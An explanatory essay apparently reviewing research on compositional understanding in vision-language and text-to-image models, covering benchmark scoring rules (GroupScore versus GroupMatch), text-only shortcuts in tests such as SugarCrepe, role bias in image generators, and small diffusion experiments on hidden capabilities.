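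"Bag of words" is a slight exaggeration if taken literally, because a true bag-of-words model would give a caption and its reordering exactly the same score. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) notes that common models usually do better than chance on ARO, though far from well. This could mean that the models make weak use of word order, or that the altered captions can be identified from their wording alone.

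### Two ways to score the same similarities

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) suspected the scoring rule because scores were below chance. Suppose a model gives these similarities, where caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The usual rule, which Zhu and colleagues call GroupScore, passes a group only if both right pairings score higher than both wrong ones:

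$$\min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21})$$

This group fails, because image 1 has a slightly higher similarity with the wrong caption (0.31) than with the right one (0.30). Zhu and colleagues propose a different rule, GroupMatch, which compares the two possible ways of pairing everything up:

$$s_{11}+s_{22} > s_{12}+s_{21}$$

Now the group passes, since the right pairing adds up to 0.58 and the wrong one to 0.51.

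The two rules have different chance levels. If the four similarities are random, all 24 rankings of them are equally likely. GroupScore requires both right pairings to rank above both wrong ones. The right pairings can be in either order, and so can the wrong ones, so four of the 24 rankings pass, and the chance level is 1/6. GroupMatch compares two sums, and each is equally likely to be larger, so its chance level is 1/2. With three pictures and three captions, the chance levels would be 1/60 for GroupScore and 1/6 for GroupMatch.

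To see why the rules disagree, we can split the four similarities into an average $m$ and three effects:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{11}&=m+a+b+d & s_{12}&=m+a-b-d\\
s_{21}&=m-a+b-d & s_{22}&=m-a-b+d
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ is how much image 1 raises similarity whatever the caption, $b$ is how much caption 1 raises it whatever the image, and $d$ is how much a right pairing adds. Only $d$ reflects knowledge of which caption goes with which image. GroupMatch passes a group whenever $d$ is positive, while GroupScore passes it only when $d$ is larger than both $|a|$ and $|b|$. In the example, $d$ is 0.0175, $a$ is 0.0325 and $b$ is −0.0225. The right pairing raises similarity, but by less than image 1 does with either caption or caption 2 does with either image.

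This explains how a model can score far below chance. If $a$ or $b$ is large, the model fails nearly every group under GroupScore, even when $d$ is positive half the time, as it would be for a guesser. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) found a case of this on an older test of spatial words. A small version of CLIP chose the right caption for 92% of pictures with one object on another, but for only 22% of those with one object under another, because it favoured "on". Across all the spatial words, it chose the right caption about half the time, yet its group score was 1.2%.

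Switching rules changes the results on Winoground dramatically. SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder like CLIP, goes from 10.25% to 67%. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, goes from 69.75% to 91.38%. But 33 of the 57 points that SigLIP-B16 gains are just the rise in the chance level. A fairer comparison rescales each score so that 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect:

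$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

| Model | GroupScore | Corrected for chance | GroupMatch | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | −11% | 60% | 20% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | −8% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 64% | 91.38% | 83% |

After the correction, SigLIP-B16 does about as well as a model that knows the answer to a third of the items and guesses the rest. Luck can't plausibly explain this, because on 400 items a guesser would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. So the dual encoders are somewhat sensitive to how the words combine, which the usual rule had hidden, but they are still far from mastering the task.

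An obvious objection to GroupMatch is that it uses a hint, that each caption belongs to exactly one image. In the example, the model scores the wrong caption higher for image 1 by 0.01 and the right caption higher for image 2 by 0.08. Because GroupMatch can use each caption only once, the larger difference decides both matches, much as a student can fill in the last answer of a matching exercise by elimination. Someone searching a photo library for "grass in a mug" has no such hint to give the search engine.

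Zhu and colleagues also convert their results back to the usual rule by training a model on the pairings it picks under GroupMatch until it passes GroupScore too. The training doesn't use the right answers, but it does use the test items and the same hint. This gets GPT-4.1 past the human score of 85.5%. That comparison isn't fair to people, who judged each picture and caption separately. Any group that passes GroupScore also passes GroupMatch, so people would score at least 85.5% under the more lenient rule, and probably much higher.

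They tried weakening the hint by pooling all 800 pictures and 800 captions and looking for the best overall one-to-one pairing. SigLIP-B16 paired 44% of the pictures correctly. Even with 800 captions to choose from, this isn't evidence of sensitivity to word order, because a model that always narrowed the choice to the right two captions and then picked one at random would score 50% on average.

GroupScore is closer to what a search engine has to do, but GroupMatch seems better for testing whether a model has any grasp of the combination. For that question, a general preference for one picture or caption looks like an auxiliary factor, and GroupMatch removes it without revealing which pairing is right. On ColorSwap, a test in which the captions exchange colours, SigLIP-B16 scores 30% under GroupScore and 88% under GroupMatch, or 76% after correcting for chance. A model that ignored word order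 would score only at chance under GroupMatch. But SigLIP-B16 might still not be binding colours to objects. It could be giving extra weight to the first colour in the caption and matching it to the most prominent colour in the picture.

### Tests that a model can pass without looking

Other tests have the opposite problem and make models look better than they are. ARO and similar tests keep the picture the same and change its caption. The changed captions are often odd, so a model can pick the true one without using the picture. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ARO in which the true caption is "The boy is playing in the park" and the false one is "The park is playing in the boy".

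In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues released SugarCrepe to replace earlier tests. They had found that text-only models could exploit differences between the true and false captions in those tests, as Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) recount in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. For SugarCrepe, a language model wrote more natural false captions, people checked them, and a filter removed items that two text-only models could solve too easily.

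The repair didn't fully work. Udandarao and colleagues surveyed 17 tests of composition for shortcuts. They compared CLIP on three of these tests with two methods that don't use the picture. One picks the caption that the language model LLaMA-13B rates as more probable. The other does the same with a model trained to write captions for pictures, but gives it no picture during the test. The table shows the best variant of each method, and guessing would score 50%.

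| Test | CLIP | LLaMA, no picture | Caption model, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, all items | 72.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 64.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 61.4% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
| SugarCrepe, object replaced | 90.9% | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| VALSE | 64.0% | 65.4% | 62.8% |
| VL-Checklist | 71.6% | 71.1% | 79.2% |

Caption length can reveal the answer in SugarCrepe. Some false captions add an object or attribute to the true one, which makes them longer and therefore less probable. LLaMA got over 90% of these items right. The filter didn't prevent this because it was tuned to particular models. On the items with an added object, one of the models used for filtering scored 46%, but a closely related model scored 97%.

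These results show that a good score on such a test is little evidence that a model understands composition. In the swapped items, which are the closest to our original example, the right caption usually describes the familiar scene. A model that always assumed the astronaut was riding the horse would do well on SugarCrepe and badly on "a horse riding an astronaut". The results don't show that CLIP used the shortcuts. On the swapped captions, it did worse than the methods that had no access to the images, so it evidently wasn't taking full advantage of them.

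Udandarao and colleagues recommend tests with several pictures and several captions, like Winoground. A method that ignores the picture gives a caption the same score with either image, so $d$ is zero and the method can't pass under either rule. This is a good reason to keep the two-by-two format, whichever scoring rule one prefers.

### Pictures that differ in one detail

Winoground's captions are nearly minimal pairs, but its paired photographs differ in more than what the captions describe. The photographs of the mug in the grass and the grass in the mug, for example, may also differ in lighting, background and camera angle, any of which could help or hinder a model. Delisle and Perona compared the paired pictures in Winoground and several similar tests and found that about 97% of the pixels differ.

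Their own test, CompoSET, uses pairs of images that are much more alike. They started with 80 generated scenes and had an image model change one thing at a time, such as turning a red tin blue. One author checked every result and discarded 22% of the attempts. In the remaining 1,776 pairs, the two images differ in 8% of their pixels on average. The pairs cover 16 kinds of change, including colour, number, position and who does what.

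Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and none reached the chance level of 16.7% under GroupScore. The best, a large version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%. It scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier two-by-two test with less similar pictures. They conclude that recent progress by dual encoders is probably an artefact of the tests' design.

That conclusion may be too strong, because near-identical pictures make the scoring rule harder to satisfy. When two pictures are almost the same, swapping them hardly changes any similarity, so the effect of a right pairing ($d$) has to be small. The general preference for one caption ($b$) doesn't shrink in the same way. GroupScore requires $d$ to exceed $b$, so even a model that binds just as well as before is more likely to fail. The results fit this explanation. All 22 models did worse at choosing the right caption for each picture, where $b$ affects the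 choice, than at choosing the right picture for each caption, where it doesn't. Scoring the same similarities with GroupMatch would show how much of the failure is due to the rule.

A comparison within CompoSET is more convincing. When one object changes colour, a model can succeed by detecting the new colour, but when two objects swap colours, both colours appear in both pictures and both captions, so the model has to match each colour to its object.

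| Change | GroupScore across the 22 dual encoders |
|---|---|
| One object changes colour | 17.2% to 52.4% |
| Two objects exchange colours | 5.8% or less for 21 of them, 18.6% for the other |
| One object changes material | 1.7% to 16.4% |
| Two objects exchange materials | 0% to 4.3% |

Every model did worse on the exchanges, for both colour and material. Each comparison uses the same scenes and scoring rule, so this is good evidence that dual encoders are much better at detecting an attribute than at binding it to an object. The best model on colour exchanges, DreamLIP, was trained on unusually detailed captions.

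Delisle and Perona go further and say that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, since most score far below chance on colour exchanges. But a fixed preference can produce such scores without any tendency to get the pairing backwards, as their example of "on" and "under" shows. To support the stronger claim, they'd need to show that $d$ is usually negative.

CompoSET also includes 45 pairs in which two characters exchange roles, the closest it has to the horse and the astronaut. None of the 14 encoders with detailed results passed more than 3% of these pairs. There are too few pairs to compare the encoders with one another, but enough to see that all of them did badly.

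### How much comes from combining

Most of the encoders did worse on CompoSET when the captions were longer, even though the important phrase stayed the same. A model may struggle with complex captions because it fails to recognise the parts or because it fails to combine them. Gandhi and colleagues built a test called COMPASS to measure how much each contributes.

They took 5,000 photographs that already had lists of objects, attributes and relations, and had a language model turn parts of these lists into captions. One caption reads "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." Its five elements are three objects, one attribute and one relation. For each element, they made a false caption by changing only that element, for example by replacing the sofa with a chair. They also tested each element in its own short caption, so the model being tested had to choose between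 "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image".

A model passes the combined test if it scores the full caption higher than every false version. It passes the separate test if it gets every short comparison right. Gandhi and colleagues treat the separate score minus the combined score as the drop in performance caused by combining.

| Model | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
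|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| PE-CLIP | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| BLIP-L | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

The figures are in percentage points, averaged over captions of different lengths. Most are positive but small, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the parts accounts for only some of the difficulty. The exceptions are NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, which had extra training on captions with small errors. CE-CLIP did better on the full captions than on the separate parts.

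One reason to be careful with these figures is that the two tests have different chance levels. With $N$ elements, a guesser passes the combined test with probability $1/(N+1)$, because it has to pick the true caption out of $N+1$. It passes the separate test with probability $1/2^N$, because it has to get $N$ separate two-way choices right. For five elements, these are 17% and 3%, so guessing alone would produce a gap of −14 points between the separate and combined scores. The positive gaps may therefore understate how much combining elements lowers performance, and CE-CLIP's negative gaps may partly be an artefact.

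The more important reason here is that Gandhi and colleagues always chose replacements that weren't in the list for that picture. If the false caption mentions a chair, there is normally no chair in the photograph, so a model can reject the caption by checking its words one at a time. A model that ignored word order could pass the whole test if it recognized what each word referred to perfectly. COMPASS usefully measures how much worse a model does when it handles several elements at once, but it doesn't measure binding, so a model could show no gap and still be unable to tell who is riding whom.

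Gandhi and colleagues also found that each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of caption. Additional objects usually lowered accuracy on objects. But adding elements of a different type from the one being tested mostly didn't lower accuracy, and often raised it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model may have a limited capacity to represent several things of the same type. This resembles Alexander's idea that image generators lose track of details in a long request, except that the limit would apply to each type separately.

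The design of the test may explain some of this pattern. Each caption in this part came with four false versions. If a caption has only one attribute, all four change that attribute, so a model that identifies it correctly will reject them all. If a caption has four attributes, the false versions can change different ones, so the model has to identify all four correctly. Accuracy on attributes would then fall as their number rises, and adding objects would make no difference, even if the attributes didn't compete with each other.

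### Models that read the picture and caption together

Most of these results are for dual encoders. Multimodal language models, which keep the caption's word order, can do much better.

The difference is large on Winoground, even with the strict rule. No model in 2022 had a group score above 14.5%. Zhu and colleagues report that the best earlier result was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with special prompting, and that GPT-4.1 reached 69.75% without any of their adjustments. On ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 scored 91%. A model that couldn't tell which object had which colour couldn't do this, so the idea that composition is missing doesn't fit GPT-4.1, at least for colours in simple scenes.

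Being able to generate text doesn't by itself give a model a high score on Winoground. SmolVLM-256M, a very small multimodal language model, scored 7.25%, the same as CLIP-B16. With GroupMatch it scored 61.75%, close to CLIP-B16's score. So GPT-4.1's advantage probably comes in large part from its size and training as well as its architecture.

These models are also harder to score fairly, because they don't naturally produce a similarity score. One method uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the caption describes the picture, and another uses the probability that it would write the caption for that picture. Delisle and Perona tried the second method on Qwen2-VL, using 200 of CompoSET's pairs. The model chose the right caption for both pictures in 36.5% of the pairs, but the right picture for both captions in only 0.5%. They attribute the 0.5% to differences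 between pictures that affect the probability of any caption, which is the effect $a$ again.

For commercial models, they showed two options and asked which was right. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second, so they asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

| Model | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | Everything right |
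|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The scores in the last column aren't directly comparable with the dual encoders' scores, because here the model makes four separate choices. Random guessing would get all four right only one time in 16, or about 6%. Haiku and Gemini both scored about twice that, so neither is below chance. Sonnet scored far higher, though it may have had a small advantage because it also wrote the captions.

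All three models did much worse at choosing between two pictures than between two captions. A problem with grammar should affect both tasks, since the model has to understand the caption either way. The extra difficulty with pictures seems more likely to come from comparing two nearly identical images, or from the tendency to favour one position. Sonnet's 42.5% also combines colour swaps with changes in number, material and position, so we can't tell from it how often binding was the problem.

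GPT-4.1 and these three models are all older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may well score higher. Dual encoders bind attributes to objects poorly, but even the older scores show that multimodal language models don't necessarily do the same. GPT-4.1 mostly matches colours to the right objects.

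## Training data and small models trained for the purpose

When a finished model fails, it's hard to tell whether networks of its kind can't combine concepts or whether its training did little to reward learning how. One way to investigate is to examine the training data, as Lovering and Pavlick could for Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training captions are public.

Lovering and Pavlick ran a parser over about 1.4 billion captions and found a subject, a verb and an object in roughly a tenth of them. From these triads, such as "dog, chase, ball", they chose about 769 that someone could draw. The model made one picture for each, and five people rated how well it matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Lovering and Pavlick then used regression to estimate how much the rating changes when a triad, or its reversal, becomes ten times as frequent in the captions.

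Across all prompts, a tenfold increase in a triad's frequency was associated with a rating 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tenfold increase in the frequency of its reversal was associated with a rating 0.20 lower. These effects are large, but they varied by kind of prompt.

| Order that the captions contain | Effect of the triad's own frequency | Effect of the reversal's frequency |
|---|---|---|
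| Only the requested order | +0.31 | |
| Both, the requested order more often | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both, the reversed order more often | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Only the reversed order | | −0.06 |

"A horse riding an astronaut" belongs in one of the bottom two rows, where the reversal's effect is small enough to be due to chance. Lovering and Pavlick had expected the effect to be strongest there. They found no strong evidence that the model fails on the horse riding the astronaut because the opposite scene is common. For triads that never appeared in the captions, a better predictor of failure was whether the subject usually appears as an object. Balls are usually chased, and the model was bad at drawing a ball as the chaser, whether or not the captions often described a dog chasing a ball.

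Lovering and Pavlick also had people rate each picture against the reversed prompt. If models tend to draw a common scene when prompted for its reversal, pictures made for "ball chasing dog" should look more like a dog chasing a ball when that scene is more common. For prompts in the rarer order, the estimated effect was only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This isn't strong evidence that there is no effect, because the counts were noisy. When they checked 100 parsed captions by hand, 36 did not contain a real triad, and such noise usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

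They took their results to suggest that the model uses a "mix-and-match" strategy instead of abstract rules for combining words. The results fit the missing composition reading, on which success follows familiarity. But, like Imagen's failure, they would also fit a model that uses grammar and has a strong prior (an initial preference) for the familiar scene. Suppose the prior favours the familiar arrangement 9 to 1. A model that ignores word order will draw that arrangement 90% of the time for either prompt, so it gets 90% of the usual prompts right and 10% of the reversed ones. If word order instead multiplies the odds of the requested arrangement by ten, the model gets 99% of the usual prompts right and 53% of the reversed ones. With a prior of 99 to 1, success on the reversed prompts falls to 1% without grammar and 9% with it.

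So we can't tell from a frequency effect whether the model uses grammar. To find out, we would need success rates for each prompt and its reversal, which Lovering and Pavlick couldn't calculate because they made only one picture per prompt.

### Competition from the familiar scene

A rare scene may be hard to draw because it seldom appears in the training data or because the reverse scene appears often. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that the second cause matters more. They observed that models fail on "mouse chasing cat" but can draw "mouse chasing boy". Both scenes are rare, but only the first competes with a common reverse scene, a cat chasing a mouse.

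Malakouti and Kovashka tested five image models on ten actions, including chasing, riding and carrying, with each action in its usual and its reversed order. A scoring program rated how well each picture matched both descriptions. Their main result is that all five models favoured the familiar scene even when the prompt asked for the reverse. Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the models used word order at all. The table shows how many points higher the familiar description scored than the reversed one.

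| Model | After the usual prompt | After the reversed prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 26.3 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| AuraFlow2 | 23.6 | 10.1 | 13.5 |

If a model ignored word order, its two scores would be about equal, and SDXL's nearly are. The other four models shifted by 12 to 14 points, so word order seems to have had some effect on them, though a model that followed both prompts equally well would have shifted by about 50 points. The scoring program may also favour familiar scenes, but that would affect both columns, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. DALL-E 3's shift could come from its prompt rewriter. For the others, the pattern looks like a weak use of grammar combined with a strong prior for familiar scenes, though ten actions are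 too few for precise estimates.

An image model can draw a familiar scene when asked for its reverse, even if the reverse isn't strange. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly 21 times out of 30 but did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog".

Malakouti and Kovashka then trained SDXL further on pictures of related scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. Before this training, SDXL's pictures for reversed prompts, such as a mouse chasing a cat, scored 23.1 points higher for the familiar scene than for the requested one. Afterward the gap was 7.9 points. They conclude that the failure comes from skewed data and not from a fundamental limit of the model. However, the gap shrank mainly because the score for the familiar scene dropped from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the requested scene only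 rose from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, SDXL mostly learned to avoid the familiar scene rather than to draw the requested one. But people preferred the new pictures to SDXL's originals in 69% of comparisons.

### Several skills at once

It is rarely practical to retrain a large model just to test the effect of changing a few captions, so some researchers train small models on data that they control completely. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from these in one property, then prompted it to generate the other four. Each prompt was a list of three numbers, one for each property, so failures could not come from misinterpreting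 a sentence.

The model learned the training combinations first. It then learned the new combinations that differ from a training example in one property, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the 4th pass through the data, but the model was still drawing almost everything in red at the 10th. Its drawings of the small blue triangle became correct quite suddenly, only around the 40th pass.

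Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplying success rates, since a picture is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. Suppose shape and size are each right 95% of the time and colour only 10%. The product of the three rates is 9%. If colour improves to 90%, the product jumps to 81%, while the average rises only from 67% to 93%.

They also give a simple model of how this works with more skills. If a network has a chance $p$ of learning each skill at every step, never forgets one, and learns them independently, the chance that it has all $n$ skills after $t$ steps is

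$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.05, this gives the following figures.

| Steps | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 64% | 87% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Three skills together | 26% | 66% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| Ten skills together | 1% | 25% | 62% | 85% | 94% |

Between steps 20 and 60, each single skill improves from 64% to 95%, while a task that needs ten of them goes from almost always failing to succeeding most of the time. Someone who tested only the ten-skill task at step 20 might conclude that the network was far from learning it. This is a good reason not to infer that a model lacks the individual skills when it fails on a complex prompt.

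The lack of a component skill may not fully explain why the model was late to draw small blue triangles. It could already draw blue circles, since they were in its training data. It struggled to make a small triangle blue, so the "colour skill" that arrived late was the skill of applying a known colour to a new combination. Multiplying the three rates explains why the overall rate stayed low until then, but not why the colour rate did.

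In another experiment, one value of a property appeared only on triangles in the training data. When Okawa and colleagues asked for circles with that value, the model drew triangles. Further training on one of the missing combinations didn't fix this. The original training data gave the model no way to know that the value and the shape were separate, so what looks like an inability to combine concepts may come from the data. A person who had seen only those examples could have made the same mistake.

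### Right pictures that the plain prompt doesn't produce

Some of the same researchers then asked whether a model might have an ability before its prompts can bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested them on small blue ones. They made 2,048 pictures of each kind, at 32 by 32 pixels. The prompt was again a list of numbers giving the colour and size.

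The researchers tracked the learning in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each property. At regular points in training, they asked the model for small blue circles and had classifiers judge the colour and size of the results. If red and large count as 0 and blue and small count as 1, the model should end up at (1, 1). The path it takes shows which property it gets right first.

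The order depends on what they call the concept signal. Write $\mathcal{G}(z)$ for the picture that goes with a list of properties $z$. The signal for property $i$ is how much the picture changes when that property changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Park and colleagues varied how much the colours and the sizes differed, and found that the models learned a property faster when its signal was stronger. A bright red and a bright blue, for example, give a stronger colour signal than two similar purples.

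Early in training, the models didn't combine the two properties. When asked for a small blue circle, they drew something close to one of the training classes. They drew small red circles if the size signal was stronger and large blue ones if the colour signal was stronger. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. Image generators do something similar with the horse and the astronaut, in that the output matches part of the request and the rest comes from a familiar example. Later in training, the models' path through concept space turned sharply towards small blue circles.

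They suspected that the models could already combine colour and size at the turn, before the plain prompt worked. To test this, they saved copies of five models during training and tried two interventions on the copies.

- **Overprompting.** They asked for a stronger blue than the training pictures contained. Where the plain prompt gave the colour as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they tried values up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
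- **Latent intervention.** The network converts the prompt into an internal vector $h$. They added some of the direction that stands for blue and removed some of the direction that stands for large, which gives $h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}}$.

With the plain prompt, some of the five models drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either intervention, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues conclude that the models had a hidden capability, which they describe in terms of competence and performance. In their view, a model first learns to combine the properties and later learns to connect the prompt to that ability.

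This is the clearest experimental case of something like a brittle mapping. The researchers tried several strengths of each intervention and, at least for overprompting, reported the best result, which will have raised the scores somewhat. But choosing the best strength doesn't explain why two different methods began to work at about the same point in all five runs.

They repeated part of the experiment with photographs of faces. A model trained without any pictures of women in hats didn't draw them from the plain prompt within 2 million training steps, but it did under latent intervention from about step 500,000. In a similar test with smiling women, the model showed the same early bias towards a training class and hadn't fully overcome it after 2 million steps.

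### Prompts that leave out the obvious

Captions often leave out what the writer takes for granted. People write "strawberry" rather than "red strawberry", so training on captions does little to teach a model to separate the fruit from its colour. Park and colleagues show an image generator drawing a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one.

To imitate this, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. They then asked for a blue triangle. The more often they had hidden the word, the longer the models took to learn, and the triangles went from blue to purple. When the word was always missing, the triangles came out red. These last models had learned that "triangle" means a red triangle, which is reasonable given such prompts.

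When captions left out the word half of the time, three of five models still couldn't draw a blue triangle from a normal prompt after 2,000 training steps. With overprompting, all five could after about 1,000. So a model trained on incomplete captions can have an ability that normal prompts don't bring out. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) also found that models combine properties less well if their training prompts don't fully describe the pictures.

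The same mechanism may also apply to riding, though Park and colleagues didn't test relations. A caption for a photograph of an astronaut on a horse rarely needs to say who is on top, so a model could learn to treat "riding", "horse" and "astronaut" together as one fixed arrangement.

### What an intervention might add

A sceptic could object that the intervention gave the model what it was missing. The model kept drawing small circles in red, so the researchers added blue. Similarly, "on the astronaut's shoulders" gave Imagen the arrangement it hadn't inferred from "riding".

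The timing partly answers this objection. If adding blue were enough, it should have worked throughout training, but it worked only after about 6,000 steps. Increasing the guidance weight, which strengthens the prompt's influence, also helped only after that point. So the network must have learned something by then that let it draw a small blue circle, a combination it had never seen.

But this doesn't show that the model had fully learned what the plain prompt meant. It may have responded to the colour correctly but too weakly, so that asking for a stronger blue made up the difference. The experiment fits either a hidden capability or a half-learned skill, and the choice between those descriptions seems to depend mostly on where one sets the threshold on a continuous scale.

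Another test by Park and colleagues is more open to the objection. They took the part of the fully trained network that converts the prompt into a vector and put it into earlier copies of the same network. In some runs, but not in others, the earlier copies then drew small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other interventions. This suggests that the drawing part can be ready before the part that converts the prompt, but the transplanted part carries the results of thousands of further training steps.

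A similar experiment on language models was interpreted differently. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that copying learned attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each of the others, into an earlier version of a model gives it an ability before it would normally appear. It concludes that the patterns were the bottleneck, so the earlier model lacked something it needed. The experiments are similar enough that one could describe either as revealing an ability the model already had or as supplying a missing part of it.

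It is reasonable to treat an intervention as better evidence of a hidden ability when it adds less information to the network. Strengthening one property along a direction the network already uses adds very little, while transplanting a trained part adds a lot. It would also help to try the same intervention on a network that we have independent reason to think lacks the ability, such as one trained on data in which colour and size always change together. If that network also produced small blue circles, the intervention would be supplying the combination.

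### How far this carries over to large models

Park and colleagues' models had to learn two properties with two values each, and three of the four combinations were in the training data. A large image generator must handle many thousands of objects and was trained on only a tiny fraction of their combinations. Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to research on mice or fruit flies, which can suggest mechanisms but can't be applied directly to people. Park and colleagues found that overprompting can help Stable Diffusion 1.4, but present this as a simple demonstration.

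The prompts' lack of grammar matters more for our question. Each prompt gave the colour and the size in separate places, and each picture had one object, so the model never had to work out which of two objects a colour belonged to, or who was doing what to whom. These experiments therefore can't show whether a model can work out roles from a sentence. They do show that a network can have an ability that its normal prompts don't bring out, which makes it harder to dismiss the brittle mapping reading as an excuse.

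Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to the astronaut one in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions that said which was on top. They then tested the models on pairs of icons they had never seen together in that arrangement. If every icon had appeared equally often in the top and bottom positions during training, the models got perfect scores on new pairs. If some icons had appeared in only one position, the models never reached perfect scores, and with fewer icons they stayed below 50%. Training on a larger share of the possible pairs didn't make up for this.

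This is good evidence that an ordinary diffusion model can learn the relation "on top of" and apply it to new pairs. But these models needed to see each object in each position, a limit that people don't seem to have. Someone who understands "on top of" can picture a piano on top of a cup without ever having seen a piano on top of anything. The limit fits Lovering and Pavlick's finding about balls that chase. It may also explain the failures on "a horse riding an astronaut" better than the rarity of the whole scene does, since horses hardly ever ride and astronauts hardly ever carry a rider.

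Chang and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of household objects side by side, although the scores were much lower. Models trained on skewed data got 10% to 29% of new pairs right, and a model trained on balanced data got 49%. The most common error was to draw the right objects in the wrong order. So the models learned what the objects look like more easily than which one goes where.

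### More objects and more values

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier experiments, including Okawa's and Park's, for using single objects whose properties vary continuously. Such data covers the possible combinations densely, unlike the captions people write. Jeong and colleagues built a dataset with ten colours, ten counts and ten directions from one object to another, and trained models of about 90 million parameters on it.

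When the training data included every combination, the models learned to give a sphere and a cube the right colours over 90% of the time, and did as well at placing one sphere in the right direction from another, even if some colours or directions were much rarer than others. Counting was harder. Models trained on 2,000 pictures memorised them and scored almost perfectly. Those trained on 10,000 or 50,000 scored lower because they couldn't memorise all the pictures and hadn't learned to count. Scores recovered only with 100,000 pictures. Placing the objects on a grid made counting much easier, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping many objects separate rather than understanding the number.

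Jeong and colleagues then removed between 10 and 80 of the 100 possible combinations from the training data, but kept every colour, count and direction in some of the remaining combinations. The more they removed, the worse the models did on the missing combinations. The models were still best at binding colours to objects, worse at combining a colour with a count, and worst at combining a colour with a direction. A wrong colour was usually similar to the correct one and a wrong count was usually off by one, but a wrong direction could be almost any of the others.

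They conclude that this reflects a "fundamental limitation" of current diffusion models. That seems too strong, because accuracy on missing combinations improved with more pictures, and the models were small. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) also finds that diffusion models trained in the standard way struggle to combine what they have learned when the target lies outside their training data, but it limits this conclusion to the standard method. Changing the method can help. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) took a model that failed on scenes with more objects than it had trained on and made it succeed by forcing each region of the picture to depend only on certain pixels and certain parts of the request.

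*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that variety matters more than quantity. For the same effort, models learned to combine properties better from a few pictures each of many combinations than from many pictures each of a few combinations. The researchers also asked models for several properties at once, with one outside the range of the training data. The other properties mostly stayed accurate, as Okawa and colleagues' multiplication assumes, except when the property outside the range was the object's position.

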